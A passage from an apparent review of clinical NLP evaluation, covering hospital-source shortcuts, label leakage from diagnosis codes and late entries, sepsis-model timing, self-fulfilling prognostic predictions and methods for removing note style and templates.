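Resampling had the best average worst-group accuracy over the three datasets with distinct sources, at 0.64 and 0.65, compared with 0.57 for ordinary training. LISA was next at 0.62, and most of the other methods barely improved on ordinary training. Removing the link between source and label from the training data therefore remains a strong baseline, although 0.47 on predicting death is still poor.

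Methods like DANN look more promising in pathology. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training removed hospital-specific features from models of tissue images while preserving their accuracy. The effects of a hospital's staining and scanning may be easier to separate from a tumor's appearance than its writing style is from the content of a patient's history.

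Resampling also requires researchers to know the source of every training note. With dozens of hospitals, some with few positive cases, there may be too few notes left to balance. Tan and colleagues tested only two sources at a time.

### The same patient at another hospital

The ideal behind many of these methods is counterfactual invariance, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define as

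f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

X(z) is the note staff at hospital z would have written about a patient, X(z′) is the note staff at hospital z′ would have written about the same patient, and f is the model's prediction. An invariant model gives both notes the same score. Tan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such a model's average error does not change when the label becomes more or less common at particular hospitals, provided the label's overall frequency stays the same.

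Nobody can observe both notes, so researchers check for a statistical sign of invariance. Veitch and colleagues show that the right sign depends on what causes what. If the patient's condition shapes the text, scores should have the same distribution at every hospital among patients with the condition, and also among patients without it. If the text determines the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a common cause links label and source, scores should have the same overall distribution for every source, without grouping by label.

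The choice of rule matters because enforcing the second where the first applies would force the same distribution of predicted risks on a hospital with many drug users and one with few. In an experiment with product reviews, the wrong rule made BERT more sensitive to irrelevant changes than no rule at all. It can be hard to tell which rule fits a clinical label. A patient's drug use shapes the social history, but the students who labeled SHAC assigned the labels by reading that history.

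A model can satisfy the right rule and still not be invariant, because the rule compares groups of patients. If moving hospital would raise half the patients' scores and lower the other half's by the same amount, the two hospitals' score distributions could match even though every prediction depended on the hospital. Veitch and colleagues also assume that the valid part of the text is unrelated to the source. That assumption fails when one hospital takes sicker patients, and their method then discards some valid information along with the shortcut.

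### How a shortcut passes an outside test

Suppose a model trained on hospitals A and B is tested at hospital C, which uses the same record software as A. Every note at C looks like one of A's, so the model predicts 0.37 for a note with no clinical content. The model looks well calibrated if 40% of C's patients have the condition, but its predictions are far too high if only 10% do. The AUROC may look fine in both cases, because raising every patient's score by a similar amount hardly changes their ranking.

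The last two columns of the table above fit this account. For death prediction after the reversal, downsampling raised the pooled AUPRC from 0.48 to 0.54, but the average within-source AUPRC fell from 0.57 to 0.54. Downsampling helped by making scores comparable between sources, not by improving the ranking of patients within them. A test at a single outside hospital that measures only ranking could therefore miss the shortcut's damage.

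A model's score on pooled data from several hospitals can be much higher than its score at each one. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia model on X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Its AUROC was 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined test images, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Ranking patients only by which hospital they attended gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined images.

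At a third system, in Indiana, the model's AUROC was 0.815, slightly better than its score at either training hospital. The result looks like a failure to transfer only when compared with the pooled score, which was inflated. The Indiana test exposed that inflation, but separate results for Mount Sinai and the NIH would have exposed it without any outside images.

Besides inflating that figure, the shortcut may have led the model to learn less about pneumonia, because it could score well by recognizing the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained further models on 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only where the pneumonia cases came from. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on the training hospitals' test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals' test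 images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, however, because that data included only 39 pneumonia cases.

Some cues predict the label at almost any hospital. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn that X-rays from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel, are more likely to show pneumonia. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both old and new hospitals, and that differences in how staff positioned patients also carried over. If such a cue is linked to the label in both places, a model that relies on it can still score well on the outside test. In notes, a phrase that comes with a widely used software package could have the same effect.

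More recent image research has not settled whether testing elsewhere exposes reliance on the hospital of origin. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the medical center significantly influenced every model tested. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* used images from an independent hospital to guard against shortcuts, but acknowledged that only dedicated checks for shortcuts could fully exclude them.

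### Innocent reasons for a drop

A model can score lower at a new hospital without having used a shortcut. The patients may be harder to classify. All the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. The labels may also differ. Mount Sinai's labeling program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two systems used. Differences in labels also complicated the tests of Epic's sepsis model and the Bern classifier.

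Sometimes a score drops at another site because of how it is measured. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) tested a model that writes reports on recordings of brain activity. When the model came from another site, a measure of shared words fell from 0.56 to 0.36, but a measure of similar meaning fell only from 0.87 to 0.80. The two sites had different reporting styles and kinds of visit, so the model had kept most of the content but lost the local conventions.

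DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the performance gap between hospitals before attributing it to shortcuts. Many of their Covid-19 images came from figures in scientific papers, which probably showed unusually clear disease, whereas the outside hospital's labels came from laboratory tests. They therefore relabeled the outside images, counting an image as Covid-19 only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The gap remained after this change, and also when they used simpler models.

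### A test that separates the causes

The first check needs only the training data. *Data AUDIT* (2023) screens a dataset by measuring how easily a network can detect an attribute and how much the attribute reveals about the label. These measures correspond closely to the two factors in the decomposition. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that respond to one suspected cue, such as image sharpness, and checks whether that cue alone separates positive from negative cases. For notes, the equivalent is to train a classifier to identify the hospital, then calculate the AUROC from ranking patients by hospital alone. If that AUROC is close to the model's pooled score, the pooled score is little evidence that the model relies on medically valid features.

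Next, researchers should freeze the model and resample the test notes from the original hospitals, so that the label becomes more common at one and less common at the other. The note writers, software and labeling rules stay the same, which rules out most other explanations for a drop in performance. In the example with hospitals A and B, swapping the two rates would lower the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.34. Tan and colleagues recommend shifting the rates in both directions. A drop is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model relies on the source, because one hospital's cases may be harder to classify.

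A counterfactual test can settle that doubt for the cues it covers. Researchers replace A's name, headings and standard phrases with B's, leave the clinical facts unchanged, and check whether the prediction changes. They also need a control, such as an equally long change to wording in the note that doesn't identify the hospital. DeGrave and colleagues used a similar control for X-rays and found that swapping left-right markers between images had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size.

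The outside hospital should then be one where the shortcut and the label don't match, such as a hospital with A's software and B's prevalence. Its results should include calibration as well as AUROC. If the score drops there even though resampling and swapping had little effect, the next step is to relabel a sample of that hospital's notes by the original rules and compare patients of similar age and severity. *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis* (2021) argues for measuring how much each cause, such as patient mix or equipment, contributes to such gaps.

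A drop in score came from differences in labeling if relabeling restores the score, or from differences in patients if matching the patients restores it. If swapping the headings changes predictions at a hospital where the model scores well, the model relies on a shortcut that the outside test missed. But the swap tests only the cues that somebody thought to change, and Tan and colleagues doubt that researchers can always separate the words that indicate a label from those that indicate a source.

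## Whether late entries and clinicians' own decisions are valid evidence

Ward names and headings are easy to rule out because they have nothing to do with how ill a patient is. Late entries and clinicians' decisions are harder to judge because most of them are medically relevant. They may still be invalid evidence if the information did not exist when the model made its prediction, like the addendum about hospice care in the invented discharge note. They may also be invalid if the information existed only because a clinician had already reached the conclusion that the model was supposed to help with.

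Information that becomes available only after the time of prediction is never valid evidence, whatever the model is for. Whether a clinician's recorded decision is valid evidence depends on who will use the prediction and what they already know.

### Diagnosis codes assigned after discharge

Coding staff usually finalize a patient's ICD codes from the signed notes after the patient has left. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 frequently cited studies that built prediction models from MIMIC. Ninety-two predicted an event during the same hospital stay, such as death. Of these, 37 (40%) gave the model diagnosis codes from that stay, which MIMIC's documentation warns against.

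Ramadan and colleagues showed how much the codes can reveal by training three common types of model on codes alone, without vital signs, test results or drugs. They used 422,534 admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death. Logistic regression predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.976, and the other two models came within 0.005 of that. All three outperformed published models that also used much of the rest of the record.

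The most influential codes included those for cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care, which multiplied the odds of death by 220, 113 and 98 respectively when the other codes were held constant. One model also relied heavily on the code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that a patient is probably stable if staff take the time to record a scratched eye.

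The AUROC of 0.976 doesn't show how much of the performance came from hindsight, because some codes describe conditions that staff knew about on the first day, such as diabetes or a broken leg. A model trained on codes from patients' earlier admissions would have been a useful comparison. Ramadan and colleagues also did not rebuild the 37 published models without the codes, so their review shows that the mistake is common but not how much it inflated each result.

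Using diagnosis codes to link a prediction to a knowledge base can introduce the same error. GraphCare largely avoids it when predicting death at the next hospital visit, because the codes from earlier visits are usually final by then.

### Event time and storage time

Most entries in a record have at least an event time, when something happened to the patient, and a storage time, when the information reached the record. The gap between them can be long. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* that a positive blood culture result often arrives more than a day after a nurse draws the blood.

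Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, and dies after a cardiac arrest. The table adds invented times. The model predicts death 24 hours after admission, at 9:00 on Tuesday.

| Entry | Event time | Storage time | Available at 9:00 on Tuesday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, cause unknown | Monday 9:00 | Monday 9:20 | Yes |
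| Order for a blood culture | Monday 19:50 | Monday 19:50 | Yes |
| Positive result of that culture | Monday 20:00 | Wednesday 7:00 | No |
| Creatinine result | Tuesday 6:00 | Tuesday 7:30 | Yes |
| Surgeon's examination | Tuesday 8:00 | Tuesday 13:00 | No |
| Scan showing appendicitis | Tuesday 8:30 | Tuesday 10:15 | No |
| Cardiac arrest | Friday 2:00 | Friday 2:40 | No |
| Codes for appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest | Monday to Friday | The following Thursday | No |

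A filter based on event time would wrongly let in the culture result, the surgeon's findings and the scan. The "present on admission" mark that American hospitals add to some codes doesn't justify keeping the appendicitis code. Staff add the mark after assigning the codes, so it shows when the disease began, not when anybody recorded it. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend filtering by storage time.

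Albu and colleagues recommend using the time of registration for a model's inputs and the clinically relevant time for the outcome. If the model were predicting a bloodstream infection, the infection should count from Monday evening, when the bacteria were in the patient's blood.

Even storage times can be misleading. According to Albu and colleagues, the time given for an entry in an extracted file may be when it was last changed, and most record systems don't keep a full history of changes. A note that a doctor wrote on Monday and corrected on Wednesday could then appear in its final form under either date. If an entry has no time, they suggest cautiously assigning it to the end of the period it belongs to, so a diagnosis code would count from the end of the admission.

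The choice of patients can also leak information. A researcher who selects "heart patients" by their discharge codes, or excludes everyone who died, is using information from after the time of prediction, which a live system wouldn't have.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, applied similar caution to free text. To test whether AI systems make safe decisions as a hospital stay unfolds, they split each patient's story into events and released them day by day. When the timing of an event was uncertain, they released it on the latest plausible day, so that a mistake would withhold information rather than reveal it too early.

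### Discharge words in surgeons' notes

The time an entry was stored can't always show whether it is valid evidence, because doctors also write about what they expect to happen. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, studied 1,956 planned spine operations at one academic medical center. Their model predicted which patients would go home the next day. For the 438 (22%) who did, it received only notes from the day of surgery.

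The researchers fine-tuned Bio_ClinicalBERT, the encoder behind UmlsBERT and CAST, and used SHAP to estimate how much each word affected the model's predictions. "Discharge", "dc" and phrases about leaving soon were among the most influential. They remained after the date filter because staff write phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow" on the day of the operation.

Cho and colleagues then masked words in the training notes that were both highly influential and on a list of discharge terms, and trained the same kind of model again. They left the test notes unmasked so that any difference would come from what the model had learned. AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85 and recall from 0.68 to 0.57. Precision rose from 0.61 to 0.66, and the Brier score improved from 0.093 to 0.071.

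They interpret the result as evidence that the model became more cautious and relied less on discharge words. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that they did not run a random-masking control. Such a control would retrain the model after masking the same number of equally common words unrelated to discharge. If the scores changed by similar amounts, the cause would be masking in general, which can make a model less confident whatever words it hides. A better Brier score is also weak evidence on its own, since lowering predictions that were too high would improve it.

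Masking single words also leaves plenty of hints. In the paper's example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses "tomorrow" but keeps "likely home". "Dc" is common shorthand for "discontinue" as well as "discharge", so masking it can hide the fact that a drug was stopped.

For patients who stayed longer, the date filter dropped notes written on or after the day before discharge. A hospital couldn't apply that rule to current patients, because nobody knows when they will be discharged. As described, the rule could also leave some of the longer-stay patients with notes from two or three days after surgery, which would reveal that they stayed longer. This wouldn't happen if the input included only notes from the day of surgery, as the paper says elsewhere.

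### Three models that found no discharges

An earlier paper by the same group, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, February 2026), reported the same scores before and after masking. Its training, validation and test sets also add up to 1,956, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same patients and are not independent evidence.

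The February paper adds an experiment that combined the notes with other data from the record, such as test results. After masking, three of the four models identified no next-day discharges. Cho and colleagues concluded that masking had made the models so conservative that no patient reached the 50% threshold. The table shows results for LightGBM, one of the three, along with the share of patients who went home the next day.

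| | Notes unmasked | Notes masked |
|---|---|---|
| Share going home the next day | 22% | about 4% |
| Recall | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Brier score from giving everyone the average risk | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The 22% comes from the paper's count of 70 discharges among 313 patients. The 4% follows from the fact that the masked model predicted a longer stay for every patient and was right 96% of the time. Masking words can't change how many patients went home, so the two sets of results must come from different cases or different definitions of the outcome.

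This undermines the comparison. When only 4% of patients have an outcome, few patients will reach a predicted risk of 50%, so even a good model may flag nobody. The improvement in the Brier score is also misleading, because in both columns the model's score was about half what it would have been if the model had given everyone the average risk.

Leaving out the notes may not be safer. A model in the same project that used no notes reached an AUROC of 0.95, higher than either text model, but it relied mostly on procedure codes and demographic details. Albu and colleagues warn that staff often enter procedure codes for billing, sometimes at the end of the stay.

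Cho and colleagues describe the discharge words as leakage, though they acknowledge that some may be legitimate planning. Whether the words are valid evidence depends partly on whether the note was saved before the model runs. If a surgeon saves a note at 15:00 with a plan to send the patient home, a model that runs at 18:00 can fairly use it, but one that runs at noon can't. The remaining objection to the 18:00 model is that it may only be repeating the surgeon's plan.

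### What a test order reveals

Clinicians' unwritten suspicions also leave traces in the record. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied laboratory tests for 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each type of test, they compared how well its result and its timing predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week, and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. It predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests (68%).

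White blood cell counts show how this happens. Of patients with normal counts at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with abnormally low counts and 91.4% of those with abnormally high counts at 4 p.m. As with creatinine in the kidney-injury experiment, a test at an unusual hour suggests that the doctor was worried. So does a test repeated soon after the last one. Patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test were less likely to survive than those with an abnormal count at least a year after theirs.

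The comparison put test results at some disadvantage, because each model used only one type of test at a time. A doctor or a larger model would combine many results, which together might predict survival better than timing does. Still, the study establishes that having had a test is itself informative, since it was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 types examined.

Agniel and colleagues argue that these patterns carry real information about patients' health, so researchers shouldn't treat them as noise. In their view, a model can use the patterns if its builders account for them openly. Lasko and colleagues take a similar view of the hints that radiologists use.

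In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) are more worried about such patterns. They trained models on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using demographic details, facts known on arrival, and the list of charges from the first day. The charges showed which tests and drugs staff had ordered, but no test results. They compared their models with published ones that had used the full record, including notes and results, at two hospitals.

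| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The charge-based models came close despite some disadvantages. For a patient who arrived at 23:30, for example, the "first day" lasted only half an hour. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that many prediction models may be relying on doctors' own decisions, and that a model should beat the charge-based models' scores before anyone claims it can guide individual decisions.

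That is a sensible minimum. The comparison shows that a record of what staff did is enough to predict these outcomes fairly well. But we can't tell from it what information the full-record models used, because the patients and hospitals were different and two models can reach similar scores with different information.

A model that relies on orders can also mislead the doctors who placed them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test because she suspects a dangerous condition. The result is normal, so she rules the condition out, but the model still reports a high risk because she ordered the test. If she takes this prediction as independent evidence, she may investigate further because of her own earlier suspicion.

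Withholding clinicians' written opinions only partly solves this. Chen and colleagues hid all assessments, plans, diagnoses and discharge orders from the systems they tested, and released only objective findings. But they could release results only for tests that doctors had ordered, so the choice of tests still reflected what the doctors suspected. Researchers can at least measure this effect. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* estimated how much the pattern of measurements contributed to its model's predictions.

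### Sepsis scores before treatment

An early warning is useful only if it comes before staff have noticed the problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model by this standard on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

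The researchers measured the model's performance three times, each with an earlier cutoff. They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using current orders.

| Scores included | AUROC, Epic | Share of alerts that were correct | Share of cases flagged | AUROC, comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% | – |
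| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% | 0.60 |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% | 0.51 |

Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had started treating the infection. The model seemed good when the evaluation included scores from after the diagnosis, but no better than guessing when it was limited to scores from before anyone had acted.

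Reliance on orders probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Moving the cutoff from the formal criteria to the first treatment order lowered the AUROC by 0.15 for Epic's model, but also by 0.09 for the comparison model. Both had less information at the earlier cutoff. Kamran and colleagues also used each patient's highest score before the cutoff, which may give higher scores to patients who were observed for longer. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days and had many more chances to reach a high score. This might help explain how an AUROC could fall below 0.5.

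The result still counts heavily against using the model as an early warning, because a hospital would face the same lack of early information. The problem may begin with the label, which can mark sepsis later than clinicians would treat it. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians who were shown real cases would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. A model that predicts the defined onset four hours ahead would therefore alert them, on average, three hours after they would have started treatment.

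### The palliative-care code

Palliative care relieves the symptoms of serious illness, often but not always near the end of life. A code for it was among the strongest predictors of death in Ramadan and colleagues' model. The code stands for a real medical concept, but it also records a decision that doctors often make because they expect the patient to die. It is therefore a difficult case for any definition of a valid feature.

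None of the three views on validation gives a reliable way to rule out the palliative-care code. A model that uses the code would pass a test at another hospital where doctors also refer dying patients to palliative care. Checking a knowledge base would show that the concept is genuine, and CAST kept its palliative-care feature.

In MIMIC, the palliative-care code is invalid for predictions during the same stay because coders add it after the stay. But if a palliative-care doctor visits on Tuesday and saves a note that afternoon, the note is already available to a model that runs on Wednesday.

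There is a good case for letting the model use that note. The doctor has examined the patient and talked with the family, and may have noticed things that appear nowhere else in the record. Removing her judgment would make the predictions less accurate, perhaps much less so. It would also be odd to accept a creatinine result as evidence and reject an expert's opinion based partly on the same result.

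The argument against using the note is that the model's risk score would mostly repeat the staff's own judgment, and they might mistake it for a second opinion. The note may also mean different things at different hospitals. One hospital might call the palliative-care team for pain relief soon after a cancer diagnosis, when the patient could live for years, and another only in the last days of life. A model trained at the second hospital would badly overestimate the risk at the first.

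Both sides are right, but for different uses. A bed manager forecasting how many beds will be free tomorrow doesn't know what each surgeon has decided. For her, "likely home tomorrow" is excellent evidence, and a model that gathers such plans from 200 notes saves her from phoning about each patient. Masking the discharge words would only make her forecast worse. The plans still have to be in the record when the model runs, and each hospital has to check what its own surgeons mean by them.

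For an early warning, the same words are almost useless, because the people who receive the alert wrote them. The model needs to identify patients whose danger nobody has recognized, and an AUROC over all patients can hide its failure to do so. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients die, and doctors have already referred 30 of them to palliative care, along with 10 patients who survive. A model that uses only the referrals has an AUROC of 0.87. Among the 960 patients without a referral, it gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is 0.50 and it identifies none of the 10 unexpected deaths.

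Some hospitals want to use predictions of death to decide whom to refer to palliative care. *Applications of Machine Learning in Palliative Care* describes a model that predicted death within 3 to 12 months as a stand-in for needing palliative care. For this purpose, relying on a record of an earlier referral would be circular, because the model would recommend palliative care for patients who already have it. A fair test uses patients who have no referral at the time of prediction, including those who are referred later, since excluding them would again use the future to choose the patients.

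As another solution, Albu and colleagues suggest counting contact with palliative care as part of the outcome, along with death. The model then can't score better by using the referral to predict the death that follows. The drawback is that the model learns to predict whom doctors refer as well as who dies. If doctors at that hospital tend to overlook some group of patients, the model may learn to overlook them too.

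### Predictions that make themselves come true

A decision to stop treatment can raise the risk of death as well as reflect it. When doctors and a family agree to disconnect a ventilator because they expect the patient to die, the patient usually dies, and the record then seems to confirm their expectation. A model trained on such records learns what happens to patients after clinicians stop treatment, and may present it as the natural course of the illness.

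Using the model can then strengthen the pattern. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and treats only patients with a good prognosis, who are those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to it, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the people it would have helped.

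A hypothetical example shows why the usual tests miss the harm. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and all of them used to receive radiotherapy.

| | Survival, slow-growing tumors | Survival, fast-growing tumors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| After the model, only slow-growing tumors treated | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model's AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients while its AUROC rises, in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In their simulations, harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and some gained more than 0.1 in AUROC.

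Checking calibration would reveal a change in this example, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survived. But calibration can also be poor after a model goes into use because extra care for flagged patients worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed outcomes, so it was useless for treatment decisions. The important comparison is between patients' outcomes and what they would have been under the old policy.

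Retraining can make the problem permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is under 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Without it, more of those patients die. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because it doesn't use ECMO on such patients.

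*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Hospitals would have to record when a prediction affected a decision, and the method works only if some comparable patients still receive the treatment. If every doctor follows the model, there are no such patients, and the hospital needs other evidence of the treatment's effect, such as a randomized trial or data from another hospital that still offers it.

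## Whether writing style can be separated from clinical content

A timestamp can show when a late entry was saved, but it can't separate a doctor's writing style from what she observed. Methods that suppress style, such as CAST's removal of formatting features, treat style as noise, but it can reflect the patient's condition. A note may be terse because its author always writes that way, or because the patient was deteriorating and the author had no time to write more.

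The two explanations can produce the same data. In this invented example, two doctors each write 1,000 notes, and the table shows how many of the patients die.

| | Dr. A, terse notes | Dr. A, full notes | Dr. B, terse notes | Dr. B, full notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style is habit | 80 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 16 of 800 |
| Style reflects illness | 42 of 500 | 18 of 500 | 42 of 500 | 18 of 500 |

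In both rows, 8.4% of patients with short notes die, compared with 3.6% of those with full notes. In the first row, Dr. A sees sicker patients and prefers short notes, so a model that relies on note length will fail when the rota changes. In the second, both doctors write less when a patient is sicker, so suppressing style would discard information about how sick the patient is.

### Rewriting notes in another clinician's style

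Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, base their method on the first explanation. In their causal diagram, the patient's condition Y determines X\*, the clinically relevant content of the note. X\* and the caregiver C together determine X, the finished note. C and Y are also linked because hospitals send certain patients to certain caregivers, and this link can differ between hospitals. Once X\* is known, the rest of the note adds no information about the condition.

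If the diagram is right, the ideal training set would contain every patient's note as each of the K caregivers would have written it. Training would then minimize the average error over all N patients and all K versions:

(1/NK) Σᵢ Σ_c ℓ(h(x̂ᵢ(c)), yᵢ)

Here x̂ᵢ(c) is an estimate of the note that caregiver c would have written about patient i, yᵢ is the patient's label, h is the classifier and ℓ measures its error. Since every patient now has an estimated note from every caregiver, style no longer predicts the label.

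It is difficult to rewrite a note in another caregiver's style without changing its clinical content. For example, if one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading, a language model that imitates her notes may add a false high reading to another patient's note, because it treats her patients' illness as part of her style. Feder and colleagues therefore match patients on their drugs and test results before transferring a style.

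Their main clinical experiments transfer style between numerical summaries of notes instead of writing new text. For patient i, they take the summary of an earlier progress note and add the change seen in a similar patient j, whose discharge summary caregiver c wrote:

x̂ᵢ(c) = xᵢ,pre + (xⱼ − xⱼ,pre)

The method assumes that patient i's notes would have changed the same way as patient j's under caregiver c. But the change in brackets reflects what happened to patient j as well as how the caregiver writes. If patient j recovered quickly and patient i didn't, the new version of patient i's notes may include part of patient j's recovery.

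The method still worked well on the tasks the researchers chose. They trained an encoder on MIMIC notes to find medical conditions and tested it on a separate collection, which they treated as an unseen hospital. On that collection, precision rose by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8, averaged over five runs, but there was no gain on MIMIC. The method also improved recognition of note sections at another hospital when the researchers removed the headings. Asking a language model for more training examples without matching patients helped less at the new hospitals.

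An easier alternative to rewriting notes is to balance the data, as upsampling does, by giving each note the weight P(y)P(c)/P(y,c), where y is the label and c is the caregiver. If 90 of one caregiver's 100 notes are about patients with a condition and 90 of another's 100 are about patients without it, each of the remaining 20 notes counts nine times as much as each of the other 180. Those 20 notes then carry half the total weight, so the model relies heavily on very few patients. Feder and colleagues therefore expect rewriting to need less data. In their synthetic tests, balancing did better only when the rewrites were very inaccurate.

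Both clinical tasks involve finding information already in the note, so a doctor's brevity is unlikely to matter. The results are therefore good evidence for removing style in extraction tasks, but not when predicting death.

### Deleting templates and copied text

Much of the text in hospital notes is copied or comes from templates. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 23,630 inpatient progress notes in which authors had written only 18% of the text. They had copied 46% from elsewhere, and templates supplied the remaining 36%.

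*"Note Bloat" impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks* tested whether models need the repeated text in patient notes. The researchers removed duplicated text from a public set of hospital records in two ways and compared the models on four prediction tasks. Removal usually did little harm and sometimes improved performance significantly. The researchers could also turn correct predictions into wrong ones just by adding duplicates of a patient's notes. Because the duplicates contained no new facts, this is direct evidence that the models used repetition.

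Cahoon and colleagues built TRACE, a program that also removes templates. It uses the record software's log to find which templates and earlier notes went into each note, then looks for matching passages of at least 50 characters. It deletes the template text and keeps only the first copy of any repeated passage. Where no log exists, as in MIMIC, it treats a long sentence or paragraph as a template if it appears in more than five patients' notes.

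TRACE removed 47% of the text from the records of 1,000 Stanford patients. Across groups of liver transplant, obstetric and general hospital patients, the change in F1 ranged from −0.009 to +0.004 on extraction and from −0.011 to +0.018 on predictions such as readmission and survival. Two physicians reviewed samples of the removed text without knowing its source and judged that authors had written between 0.3% and 6.6% of it.

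These results suggest that deletion is safe on average, and it saves money. But text that a note's author didn't type can still contain information about the patient. Suppose doctors insert the sentence "Patient made comfort measures only after discussion with the family" from a template. Once it appears in six patients' notes, the rule for records without a log would delete it from all of them, although it strongly suggests that a patient is dying. The rule would keep "GOALS OF CARE: discussed", the style cue in the invented discharge note, because it is too short to be deleted. An average over thousands of patients could easily hide both errors.

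Repetition can also carry information. *Artificial intelligence: revolutionizing cardiology with large language models* notes that repeated mentions may indicate an important finding. An older study of topic models, which group words that tend to occur together, suggests a compromise. In *Redundancy-Aware Topic Modeling for Patient Record Notes*, an ordinary model linked breast cancer and glaucoma, which are unrelated, because a few patients with unusually long records had both diseases and many copied notes mentioned the pair. The method that worked best kept all the text but accounted for the copying, and it outperformed deleting duplicates.

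### When the wording is the finding

Some differences in wording reflect clinical facts, such as where in the body a problem occurs. A nosebleed is called "epistaxis" and a clot in the lung is called a "pulmonary embolism", so a model that has learned the vocabulary for one part of the body may miss the same problem in another.

In *Investigating anatomical bias in clinical machine learning algorithms*, Pedersen, Laursen and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect bleeding in sentences from Danish hospital records. They left out all examples from one of eight body locations at a time, and compared the resulting classifiers with ones trained on the same number of examples from all eight. For their encoder, leaving out a location lowered the share of bleeds detected there by an average of 17.8 percentage points. When trained without gynecological examples, the encoder detected only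 64.8% of gynecological bleeds, although its overall accuracy was 93.8%.

Detection fell much more for blood clots in veins. Leaving leg clots out of the training examples lowered their detection by 89.1 points, and leaving out lung clots lowered theirs by 81.0. Arm clots were easier to detect without training examples, probably because doctors describe them with some of the same words as leg clots, such as "DVT" (deep vein thrombosis).

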